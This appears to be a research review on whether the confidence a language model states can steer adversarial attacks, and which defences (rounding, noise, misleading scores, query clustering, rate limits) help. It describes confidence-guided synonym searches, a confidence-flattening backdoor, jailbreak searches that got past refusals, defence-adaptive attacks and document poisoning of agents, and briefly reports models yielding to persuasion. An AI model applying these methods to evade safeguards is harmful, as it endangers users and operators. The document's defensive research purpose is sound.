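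An attack counted as a success if the trigger raised uncertainty by any amount. This criterion is less lenient than it sounds, because the researchers measured uncertainty in two ways and reported the lower success rate. The second measure was the number of options the model would have to list to include the right one with a chosen probability. A rate of 100% therefore means that this list grew for every question.

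The backdoor mostly kept working when the prompt or the questions changed. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the success rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral and stayed at 100% for the other three models. On medical licensing questions, which were not part of the training, the rate was 57.2% for Mistral and high for the others.

This attack threatens people who use a model that somebody else has modified, such as one downloaded from an untrusted source. It doesn't depend on asking the model how confident it is. Zeng and colleagues measured token probabilities, not stated confidence. Ji and colleagues found only a moderate link between the two, so a model with flattened probabilities might still state 90% in its reply.

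### Attacks that raise the confidence

All of these attacks make a model look less sure, but an attacker who wants a wrong answer to pass a confidence check needs the model to look more sure. The simplest method is to tell the model to state a higher confidence. Promptfoo reports that plain instructions added to a question or system prompt could do this, whether or not the model's answer was correct.

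An attacker may not need to raise the stated confidence. On TruthfulQA with a single prompt, GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of about 95% but answered only about 63% of the questions correctly. An attacker who changes the answer of such an overconfident model can usually expect it to state high confidence in the new answer. The 2026 attacks on the decision model Jev changed the answer and raised the confidence at the same time, because they searched for text that raised the probability of a wrong answer.

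An attacker can also target the user's trust without changing the model's stated confidence. Promptfoo's *AI Persuasion Trust Attack* (2026) describes a study in which an attacker reframes a model's explanation, for example by changing its style or the type of evidence it cites. This can lead people to trust a wrong answer because the explanation sounds plausible.

An attacker can also lower a model's confidence by arguing with it. Promptfoo's entry *Metacognitive Prompting Lowers Resistance* describes a study of persuasion over several turns, with models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Appeals to authority, logic or emotion lowered the models' confidence in established facts until they repeated misinformation. The entry's title also suggests that prompting a model to reflect on its own thinking made it easier to persuade. If stating a confidence has the same effect, asking for one would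 weaken the model even against an attacker who never sees the number.

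## Does better calibration make a model less robust?

The broadest of the three claims is that calibration and robustness trade off, even when the attacker never sees the model's confidence. Nobody appears to have tested this directly on language models.

### Calibration and the order of nearby inputs

An attacker can find well-calibrated confidence useless and badly calibrated confidence useful. Suppose the clinic could choose between a model of each kind. The first is right 80% of the time and always states 80%, so its ECE is zero. The second is right 60% of the time and never states less than 93%, so its ECE is at least 0.33. A patient replaces words one at a time in a message that both models label "routine", and the third replacement changes both labels to "urgent".

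| Version of the message | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Routine, 80% | Routine, 99% |
| One word replaced | Routine, 80% | Routine, 97% |
| Two words replaced | Routine, 80% | Routine, 95% |
| Three words replaced | Urgent, 80% | Urgent, 93% |

The first model's confidence never tells the patient which synonym to keep, while the second model's drops two points with each useful replacement.

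A greedy search only checks which of two confidence scores is lower. If the clinic used a formula to lower all the second model's scores but kept their order, the patient would keep the same words and make the same number of calls. The clinic could cut the ECE substantially this way without helping or hindering the attack.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee an attacker a signal either. A model could state 95% confidence on every billing message and 65% on every message about symptoms, and be right at exactly those rates. With equal numbers of each, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC about 0.73. But its confidence would depend only on the subject, so replacing a word with a synonym wouldn't change it.

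A real model's stated confidence can be uninformative even when it is poorly calibrated. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average confidences 60 to 78 points above accuracy on hard ten-option questions. Such inflated confidence could still be a useful signal if it fell as the text changed.

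Worse calibration also did not come with worse ordering in a study of 30 downloadable models by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Zhang group that attacked images. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compared stated confidence with the probability that each model gave its chosen answer. Instruction-tuned models were clearly worse calibrated than base models, which have had no such tuning (ECE 0.287 against 0.191). Yet their stated confidence followed their own probabilities at least as well, with an average correlation of 0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance. Both correlations are weak, and they were measured across different questions rather than versions of the same one.

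### Evidence from image classifiers

Image classifiers compute a probability for each label, and researchers have studied how those probabilities relate to robustness for years. One standard method of calibrating them, temperature scaling, shows that there is no unavoidable trade-off. It divides the raw score *z* for every label by the same positive number *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

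$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change which label scores highest, so the same adversarial images still fool the classifier. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much this improves calibration. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it cut the ECE from 0.025 to 0.008.

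Training that changes the model itself could still affect both calibration and robustness. Qin and colleagues mainly asked whether classifiers are worst calibrated on the images that are easiest to attack. They trained ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and the much larger ImageNet. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the predicted label. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change and measured calibration in each group.

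Confidence was generally furthest above accuracy in the groups of images that were easiest to attack, while the ECE was close to zero in the hardest. This is probably because an easily attacked image lies near the point where the label changes, so the classifier should be unsure about it, but ordinary classifiers are confident about nearly every input. ImageNet was a partial exception, since confidence was fairly well calibrated on its most easily attacked images.

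This result comes from comparing images within one model, so it can't show how better calibration affects robustness. Qin and colleagues then improved calibration by training the classifier to be less certain about easily attacked images. On CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.023 while accuracy stayed at 79.2%. Their main results cover calibration, accuracy and stability, but not whether the new classifier was harder or easier to attack.

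In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 classifiers from a public ranking of robust models with ordinary versions they trained using the same designs. Most of the robust models had gone through adversarial training, which means training on altered images with the correct labels. The robust models were less confident in their mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the researchers reported an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the ordinary ones.

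The second figure, 0.67, can't be an ECE in the usual sense. An ordinary classifier gets more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images right, so even if its confidence were always 100%, its ECE would be below 0.10. The 0.67 may be the average confidence in wrong answers, which the paper also discusses. The paper's plots of confidence in right and wrong answers also show overconfidence, so that finding doesn't depend on this figure.

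Although the robust models were less confident, Grabinski and colleagues say they were not always better calibrated on unaltered images. On those images, robust and ordinary models were about equally good at giving their errors lower confidence. The robust models' advantage appeared mainly under a white-box attack similar to those many of them had trained on. Some had also trained on extra images that the ordinary models had not, which may account for part of the difference.

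Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers to become unsure when somebody tampers with an image. Standard adversarial training teaches the model to give an altered image its correct label with full confidence. In their method, the target is a mixture of the correct label and an even split between all labels. The weight on the correct label is

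$$\lambda = \left(1 - \frac{\text{size of the change}}{\text{largest change allowed}}\right)^{10}.$$

λ is 0.35 at a tenth of the largest change and 0.001 at half of it. With λ that small and ten labels, the model learns to give each label a probability of about 10%. The system then rejects any image on which its confidence falls below a threshold, which is set to reject at most 1% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly.

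The table gives the error rate under attack among images that passed the threshold. The other models could also reject images. The attackers had full access and searched for high-confidence mistakes. The "new" attack limited the overall change to the image, while the attack used in training limited the change to each pixel.

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | Stutz and colleagues' method |
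|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | As in training | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST | New | 100% | 81.5% | 0.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | As in training | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | New | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | As in training | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | New | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

Against the familiar attack, the method did better on one dataset and worse on two, but against the new attack it did much better on all three. So protection can improve even when confidence falls steeply as an input changes, which should be ideal for guiding an attacker's search. Here the attacker needed a wrong answer with high confidence, because the system rejected answers with low confidence. A system that acted on every answer would lose that protection.

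Despite its name, the method did little to improve calibration on ordinary images. Qin and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 on CIFAR-10, about the same as with ordinary training, and 0.080 on CIFAR-100, worse than the 0.061 with ordinary training.

In image classifiers, robustness often came with modest confidence, but less reliably with low ECE. None of the three studies found that better calibration made a classifier easier to fool. But the comparisons between models measured how training for robustness affected confidence, whereas the trade-off claim is about how training for calibration affects robustness.

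### Training language models to state calibrated confidence

In the first experiment on verbal confidence, Formento and colleagues report both calibration and attack success for six combinations of model and dataset. Better calibration, meaning a lower ECE, goes with a higher success rate (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match), but a higher AUROC goes with a lower success rate (−0.89). The success rate of TextHoaxer, a label-only attack that doesn't use the confidence, has nearly the same correlation with AUROC (−0.83). Differences between the datasets therefore explain these correlations better than the quality of the confidence does.

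Better evidence would come from training a model to be calibrated and attacking it before and after. The training exists. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on questions and gets a score for each reply. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Their method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty for misjudging:

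$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Here *z* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². For example, an answer that is 80% likely to be right gets an average reward of 0.64 if the model states 80%, but only 0.60 if it states 100%. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If the reward measured calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

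Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The last three columns show averages over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other data | AUROC, other data | ECE, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
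| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy, but the improvement may also have given attackers a more useful signal. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance after training with the usual reward, but was informative after RLCR. When the RLCR model assessed the same answer several times, its confidence usually varied little, so an attacker would face less noise. These results fit Formento and colleagues' expectation that attacks like theirs will grow stronger as calibration improves, but don't confirm it, because the stated confidence might still not change when a single word does.

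Other groups have built on the idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a medical model trained with large rewards for confident correct answers and large penalties for confident mistakes.

Such training can stall on a model that always states the same number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from the confidences it produces. The usual algorithm compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. If every reply is wrong and states 95%, each earns a reward of −0.9025, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

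Damani and colleagues write that their method improves "robustness", but they seem to mean reliability across tasks, and they report no tests against adversarial attacks. No published work appears to compare how easily an attacker can fool a model before and after this kind of training.

Damani and colleagues have already released models that could be used for such a test. The versions trained with the usual reward and with RLCR share a starting model and training questions. However, the RLCR model's replies include an analysis of its uncertainty and are nearly three times as long, which could confound the comparison. When told to skip the analysis, the RLCR model writes replies closer in length to the other model's (113 tokens against 92) and still has a much lower ECE (0.09 against 0.37).

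A researcher could attack both models twice, once seeing only their answers and once also seeing their stated confidence, with the same search, synonyms and number of calls. If the calibrated model did worse even when the attacker saw only answers, the training would have weakened the model itself. If it did worse only when the attacker saw the confidence, the training would just have made the stated confidence more useful to the attacker. The comparison should use questions that both models originally answer correctly. Detecting a rise in attack success from 20% to 25% would take roughly 1,100 such questions per model, or fewer if both models get the same questions.

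### Does asking for a confidence change the answer?

Asking a model how confident it is could also make it less robust without any change in training, if the request itself made its answers less stable. On unaltered questions, this effect seems small.

The most direct evidence comes from *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026), which tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 on 463 cryptic crossword clues, with and without fields in the reply for stating confidence. Claude gave the same answer under both prompts 95.9% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the version of the prompt, about as often as when it got the identical prompt twice (96.7%). For Gemini, the figures were 98.4% to 98.7% and 99.7%. Gemini's gap amounts to three or four clues, so it could easily be chance.

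These answers may have been unusually hard to change. The models were right on at least 95% of the clues they finished in time, and few wrong words fit both the definition and the wordplay. Asking for a confidence would be most likely to affect answers that were already close to changing, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models on eight classification tasks with and without the request for a confidence. Accuracy stayed the same, although gains and losses could have cancelled out. In instruction-tuned models, the probabilities behind the answers didn't change significantly either. In base models, the request lowered the average probability of the chosen answer by two to five percentage points. Switching between two wordings of the request changed that probability by about three points, so adding the request had roughly the same effect as any other change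 to the prompt.

Whether the model gives its answer or its confidence first may matter more. In the prompts that Zhang and colleagues print, the answer comes first, so the confidence number can't influence it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) concludes that the model evaluates its answer in a separate step from producing it, which is a further reason to expect little effect when the answer comes first. A linear predictor explained about 75% of the variation in stated confidence from the model's internal state just after the answer, but only about 20% from its state just before. If the confidence comes first, however, it becomes part of the text the model uses to write its answer.

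One study hints that asking a model for its confidence could make its answers steadier. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers asked models to reconsider their answers. On a logic task, GPT-4 Turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers but also 83% of its correct ones. More elaborate requests to reconsider, especially after a question about confidence, could make models less likely to switch. The persuasion study described earlier suggests the opposite, but neither study tested small edits to the question.

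No published experiment seems to compare a model's robustness with and without the confidence question. A researcher could do this without any search by taking a fixed set of altered texts and counting how many fool the same model under three prompts: one that asks only for an answer, one that asks for a confidence after the answer, and one that asks for it before. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) contains answer-only and confidence-first prompts for maths problems, which were used to study the model's internal states. Running each prompt twice on each text would show how much the answers vary by chance. With 1,000 altered texts, the experiment would take 6,000 calls.

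## Would withholding confidence protect a system?

If an operator doesn't report a model's confidence, an attacker can't read it but can look for a substitute. Most substitutes take more calls to the model, so withholding confidence helps only if the attacker can't make or afford the extra calls. It can also deprive honest users of information they need.

### The price of a substitute

Formento and colleagues compared stated confidence with self-consistency, for which they ran each text 20 times.

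| Model and dataset | AUROC, stated | AUROC, 20 runs | ECE, stated | ECE, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SST-2 | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.126 | 0.052 |
| Llama, AG-News | 0.929 | 0.915 | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 0.661 | 0.698 | 0.049 | 0.211 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.154 | 0.068 |
| Mistral, AG-News | 0.883 | 0.924 | 0.122 | 0.084 |
| Mistral, StrategyQA | 0.636 | 0.618 | 0.130 | 0.367 |

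The ECE differs a lot between the two methods, but an attacker cares more about how the confidence scores are ordered, and the AUROCs, which measure this, never differ by more than about 0.04. Self-consistency needs far more queries. In the clinic example, a greedy search needs a confidence reading for the original message and for each of up to 50 altered ones.

| Source of the confidence | Calls per version | Calls for 51 versions |
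|---|---|---|
| Same reply as the answer | 1 | 51 |
| Second prompt | 2 | 102 |
| Self-consistency, 20 runs | 20 | 1,020 |

Formento and colleagues conclude that self-consistency would make their attack impractical. It may be impractical for a patient typing messages by hand, but a program can easily make a thousand calls. The 2026 attacks on GPT-6 Luna that counted nine votes per version cost about five cents per success.

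Estimates of confidence from 20 runs are also noisy. In the clinic example, the first useful synonym lowered the confidence from 92% to 84%. If the attacker ran each version 20 times, they would miss that drop about 29% of the time. They would then discard a useful change or need more runs.

An attacker who can write the prompt may not need to ask about confidence. CEAttack's score depends mostly on how much the 20 guesses in one reply agree, so asking for the guesses alone might be enough. Nobody seems to have tested this.

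### Attacks on systems that hide their scores

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) was an early test of how much hiding scores helps, using an attack that saw only an image classifier's final label. Like the label-only attacks on text described earlier, the attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and works back towards the original. On ResNet-50, a standard classifier, it found changes about as small as those found by attacks with full access to the model, but it took about 1.2 million calls per image. Most of those calls were used to make the changes smaller. In one example, about 10,000 calls produced a picture that people would clearly see as a cat but the classifier still labelled a Dalmatian.

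Brendel and colleagues also attacked Clarifai, a commercial service that recognised brands and celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack did not use them. It still succeeded on the examples in their paper, although it usually needed larger changes to the images than it did with the research models, and some changes left slightly visible noise.

Later label-only attacks needed fewer calls. *ADBA* (2024) saves calls by comparing two possible changes to an image without working out exactly where each would switch the label. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) reports that attacks that see an image classifier's scores need dozens of calls, while label-only attacks need thousands.

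The gap seems much smaller for text. In Formento and colleagues' experiment, successful runs of the more query-efficient label-only attack took 1.8 to 3.2 times as many queries as successful runs of CEAttack, depending on the model and dataset. Failed runs also use queries, and including them lowers the ratio to between 0.7 and 1.4 per success. Hiding the confidence from a similar attacker might therefore do little to protect the system.

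Privacy researchers reached a similar result with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident on records they trained on, so one proposed defence, MemGuard, alters the confidence scores without changing the predicted label. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got around this defence by ignoring the scores. They altered each record at random and counted how often the label stayed the same, because a label that rarely changes suggests high confidence.

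The table shows how often each attack correctly judged whether a record was in the training data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of record | Attack using scores, no defence | Attack using scores, MemGuard | Label-only attack, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Hospital stays | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Locations | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census data | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

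MemGuard appeared to block attackers completely if they kept relying on confidence scores, but it gave no protection once they switched to using only labels. The label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record. In a test on images, a more refined version matched the score-based attack with about 2,500 queries, which cost roughly 25 cents.

These models had trained on small datasets and memorised much of them, which makes membership inference easier. *OSLO* (2024) adds that label-only attacks perform poorly when the attacker can accept only a few false alarms. Hiding scores can make an attack less accurate, as the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) notes, but the labels still reveal information.

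### Where researchers have tested the defences

No published study appears to test any of the defences below on a language model against an attack that uses the model's stated confidence to guide its search. The closest evidence comes from tests against other attacks or on image classifiers.

| Defence | Evidence on language models | Evidence on image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing confidence questions | A model's refusals stopped one search | None |
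| Rounding | Searches with naturally coarse confidences | None |
| Reporting only above or below a threshold | Attacks that see only "blocked" or "allowed" | Label-only attacks |
| Adding noise | A search that coped with natural variation | Noise added to the image |
| Misleading scores | None | Tested |
| Detecting similar queries | Tested against jailbreaks | Tested |
| Rate limits | Attacks with a capped number of calls | Call counts only |
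| Training on altered inputs | Tested against other attacks | Tested |

### Refusing to answer

A developer can train a model to decline questions about its confidence, or filter those questions out before they reach the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to compare jailbreak attempts, it consistently declined, so their search had no signal to guide it.

But a refusal works only if the model recognises the request as part of an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a question about which of two prompts is more likely to get a certain reply looks less harmful. On GPT-4.1 mini, attacks using these comparisons got past the safety refusals for 98% of 50 harmful requests, compared with 56% for a search using log-probabilities. A filter that catches such questions might also block a teacher who asks which of two exam questions is clearer.

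Honest users lose more than attackers do when a model refuses every question about its confidence. Someone checking a medical claim would no longer learn that the model was unsure, and might trust the answer more.

### Rounding

Rounding hides small improvements from an attacker. Suppose the clinic's software rounds each confidence to the nearest ten points.

| Version of the message | Exact confidence in "routine" | Rounded confidence |
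|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 90% |
| Synonym A | 91% | 90% |
| Synonym B | 87% | 90% |
| Another word replaced, without B | 86% | 90% |
| Another word replaced, with B | 84% | 80% |

An attacker who sees the exact numbers keeps synonym B and continues the search from there. If the numbers are rounded, neither of the two useful replacements lowers the rounded number by itself, so a greedy search discards both. The attacker could test pairs of replacements instead, but with ten synonyms for each word, that means up to 100 tests rather than 20.

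Rounding also makes the confidence less useful to the clinic. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages with perfectly calibrated confidences spread evenly from 85% to 95%. About 100 of the labels will be wrong. If a nurse can check 500 messages, exact confidences let the clinic choose the 500 least certain, which contain about 62 of the errors. After rounding, every confidence is 90%, and a random 500 would contain about 50.

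Rounding doesn't protect the system when each word replacement changes the confidence by a large amount. In the earlier clinic run, the confidence fell from 92% to 84%, 71% and 58%. After rounding, the attacker would still see it fall from 90% to 80%, 70% and 60%. This fits the earlier finding that coarse ratings gave attackers almost no guidance when they made tiny changes to an image, but some when they replaced words.

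### Reporting only above or below a threshold

The clinic could also report only whether a confidence score is above 90%. If its staff always use that cut-off, they lose nothing, but another clinic that wanted to use 80% could not do so from these reports.

An attacker would learn when the confidence for a message crosses 90%, which may happen well before the label changes. In the earlier run, the attacker would see that the first useful synonym had helped but would not see the next two improvements.

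An attacker can succeed with even less information, such as a yes-or-no signal, but may need thousands of calls. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, attacked a language model that screened requests for harmful content. Their attacks relied only on whether the model blocked each request. One got 77% of 35 harmful requests past the screen using up to 250,000 queries for each, and another got 80% past it using up to 9,600.

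### Adding noise

If the clinic adds random noise to each confidence, an attacker can send the same message several times and average the results. If the noise has a standard deviation of ten points, the attacker needs about 22 readings of each version to rank two versions correctly 95% of the time when their true confidences differ by five points. Testing 51 versions would take 1,122 calls, slightly more than self-consistency would need with 20 runs.

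An honest user who asks only once gets the full ten points of noise. The clinic could add the same noise every time it gets the same message, so repeating the message would reveal nothing new, but an attacker might get different noise by adding a space to the message. Small amounts of noise may not help much anyway. The probabilities from the decision model Jev varied by three or four points between identical requests, but the search that used them still worked.

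Chen and colleagues tested a related defence that adds noise to the image before the model classifies it. They compared it with two other defences on CIFAR-10, using the Square Attack described earlier.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | ECE | Accuracy after 100 attack queries | Accuracy after 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.035 | 39.4% | 0.1% |
| Noise added to the image | 91.1% | 0.063 | 60.8% | 49.2% |
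| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 0.110 | 78.3% | 67.4% |
| Misleading scores | 94.8% | 0.025 | 81.4% | 80.6% |

Adding noise prevented about half of the accuracy loss from the attack, but it also made the classifier less accurate for everyone and almost doubled its calibration error.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

The best result in the table comes from Chen and colleagues' own defence, which changes the reported scores so that progress looks like failure. It uses the gap *m* between the raw scores of the most likely label and the runner-up. The gap shrinks to zero as the image approaches a change of label. The defence divides the possible gaps into intervals six units wide and reverses the order within each one:

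$$m_{\text{reported}} = c - (m - c)$$

Here *c* is the midpoint of the interval that contains *m*, so for the interval from 0 to 6, *c* is 3. If an attacker reduces the true gap from 5 to 4 and then to 1, the reported gap rises from 1 to 2 and then to 5. A greedy attacker therefore discards the changes that would help it. The defence also adjusts the scores to keep the most likely label's probability close to a calibrated value.

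An attacker who works out the trick can keep the changes that seem to make the attack less successful. This reduced accuracy after 100 queries from 81.4% to 57.3%. Chen and colleagues also tested a smoother version of the defence, which makes the reported gap rise and fall in waves. It held accuracy at 76.4% or more against two adapted attacks, but those tests stopped at 100 queries. They acknowledge that their defence does nothing against label-only attacks or adversarial images prepared on another model.

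Chen and colleagues' calibration result slightly favors their method, because the method included a calibration step and the classifier they compared it with did not. They also found that making the scores more misleading tended to raise the expected calibration error (ECE), so calibrating the classifier without making its scores misleading might have given users better-calibrated scores.

The defence may not work for a single stated confidence, because with only two labels, the gap between their scores determines the probability. A gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 5 means 99.3%, so swapping them would make the less certain answer look more certain. With ten labels, the software has some freedom to change the gap between the top two scores without changing the top probability as much.

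Narrower intervals would do less harm, but they would protect less against word replacements. If the clinic reversed the order within each ten-point interval, the confidences in the earlier run (92%, 84%, 71% and 58%) would become 98%, 86%, 79% and 52%. They would still fall at every step, so the attacker would make the same choices.

### Detecting similar queries

A confidence-guided search produces many versions of nearly the same text. Sabolić and colleagues tested a system that looks for these versions across all users' traffic by grouping requests with similar meanings. Once a group contains five requests, a second language model uses a sample of them to classify the whole group as harmful or harmless. If the group is classified as harmful, the system blocks every later request that falls into it.

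This cut the success rates of the two standard attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. Sabolić and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the defence and reached success rates of up to 100%. The system also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% when the first model judged each request separately. A clinic that receives 1,000 harmless messages a day would have 35 of them blocked instead of three or four.

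The second model would have a harder task at the clinic, because fifty versions of a message about a sore throat contain nothing harmful to detect, and many real patients write similar messages. But the clinic knows who sent each message, information that Sabolić and colleagues' system lacked, so it could easily spot fifty versions from one patient in an afternoon.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to attackers who try to extract a developer's hidden instructions. Its defence, AdvGuard, also records how similar the queries are to one another. Formento and colleagues suggest checking for falling confidences but did not test this.

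### Rate limits

Withholding the confidence and limiting calls work better together than either does alone. With a limit of 100 calls a day, the clinic search takes one day if the confidence comes with the answer and 11 days if the attacker has to use self-consistency. At 100 calls a day, the 1.2 million calls that Brendel and colleagues' attack made per image would take about 33 years.

An attacker with 11 accounts could finish the 11-day search in one day. For this reason, Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that query limits would stop membership inference. A limit is more useful where accounts are hard to get, such as at a clinic that checks patients' identities.

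A limit on calls also has to suit the model. PivotAttack needed only labels and 100 calls per text to defeat one small model almost completely. A limit low enough to stop that attack would also block a company that sorts thousands of documents a day, unless the operator exempted it.

### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training tries to make adversarial examples rarer, whereas the other defences make them harder to find. Formento and colleagues suggest further training on altered texts that change a model's answer, which they hope would also improve calibration. Researchers have trained language models in similar ways to resist word replacements and jailbreaks, but Formento and colleagues did not test the approach against their own attack.

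In Chen and colleagues' tests, adversarial training made image models less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by almost eight points and the calibration error tripled. On ImageNet, the two adversarially trained models lost 11 and 14 points of accuracy, although their calibration improved.

Another difficulty with text is that the altered examples may no longer fit their original labels. The film review that became "a blithely serious heed at young women" is a doubtful example of a positive review. Training on many such texts could teach a model to ignore real changes in meaning, so someone would have to check the labels first.

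### What the researchers recommend

Formento and colleagues argue against blocking or degrading confidence elicitation because researchers are actively trying to make stated confidence a normal part of how language models work. This argument is about usefulness and doesn't address whether blocking elicitation would stop the attack.

Zhang and colleagues are more willing to restrict confidence reports. They suggest training models to refuse feedback that could guide an attack, limiting confidence reports for security-sensitive queries, and detecting long runs of similar queries. They didn't test these measures, and they warn that the measures could harm legitimate uses. A rule about security-sensitive queries would also be hard to apply at the clinic, because an attacker's message looks like any other patient's.

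The two positions are compatible if operators decide who sees the confidence instead of whether the model produces it. The clinic's software needs the number to route messages, but the patients who write them don't. The clinic could hide it from patients without losing anything, and an attacker would then see only the routing decision. A lawyer who asks a model about a contract, however, needs to see the confidence. The lawyer also has little reason to attack the model's answer, so showing the confidence adds little risk if nobody else can send variants of the question and read the replies.

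## Which deployed systems are exposed, and what is at stake?

How much a stated confidence helps an attacker depends heavily on the system around the model. Formento and colleagues assumed that the target's model and confidence prompts stay the same and that the attacker fully controls the input text. Few products match these assumptions exactly, but operators can check how closely their own products do.

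### What an operator can check

1. Who writes the text that reaches the model, and who can change the developer's instructions?
2. Can an outsider submit many versions of the same input?
3. Does the outsider see the confidence, or anything that depends on it?
4. Does the system answer questions about itself that somebody adds to the input?
5. What does an outsider gain if the answer or the confidence changes?

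Access to the system prompt is the most dangerous kind of access, because one change affects every user. Obadinma and Zhu point out that if an attacker inserts a confidence-lowering string there, the model gives distorted confidence scores to all later users, even those who ask harmless questions.

Some of these checks take only minutes. An employee can send 50 versions of one text from an ordinary account and see whether anything blocks them. They can also ask in the input how certain the model is. A chatbot will usually answer, but software that accepts only four possible labels from the model will discard the reply.

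Limits on the live system protect it less if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone who knows which model a company uses can often pay for access to the same model, although the company's hidden instructions may make its version behave differently.

### Four kinds of system

The table gives typical answers for four kinds of system. Individual products will differ.

| | Public chatbot | Content-moderation classifier | Clinical decision aid used by staff | Agent that reads outside documents |
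|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders write | The whole conversation, apart from hidden instructions | The post, but not the prompt | Sometimes a letter or message that staff paste in | Web pages, emails and files |
| Many versions? | Yes, within rate limits | Yes, if new accounts are cheap | Rarely | Yes, on their own copy of the agent |
| Do they see the confidence? | If they ask | Usually only whether the post stays up | No | Rarely |
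| Does it answer added questions? | Yes | No, if it can return only a label | To staff only | Usually only to its user |
| What they gain | Usually little | A banned post stays up, or a rival's comes down | Faster treatment, a prescription or a payment | The agent leaks data or spends money |

A public chatbot is the easiest system for an attacker to reach, but usually the one they have least reason to attack. A user who gets it to call a negative film review positive affects no one else. The incentive is stronger if the chatbot can approve refunds, or if the user wants content it would normally refuse to produce.

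With content moderation, the person who writes the post also benefits from a wrong label. What that person can see depends on the operator. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, for example, a developer using the API can choose whether the moderation model returns scores or blocks the text. A website that passed those scores on to its users would give them soft-label access. Even without scores, a long delay before a post appears suggests that it went to a human reviewer.

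An attack on a clinical aid has more serious consequences, but there are fewer opportunities for one. The doctor who sees the confidence score has no reason to manipulate the answer, and a patient who wrote the referral request usually gets one attempt and doesn't see the score. In the clinic from the earlier examples, by contrast, patients' messages went straight to the model.

Agents often read documents written by people whose interests oppose those of the person giving the instructions. An attacker can refine a document on a private copy of the agent, then publish it and wait for the deployed agent to read it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files, and strongly recommends checking the files the model can read.

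Asking an agent to voice its doubts may not make it act on them. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model misleading documents over several turns. When the prompt invited the model to express uncertainty, it acknowledged the conflict between sources far more often, but usually still gave an answer the researchers classed as dangerous.

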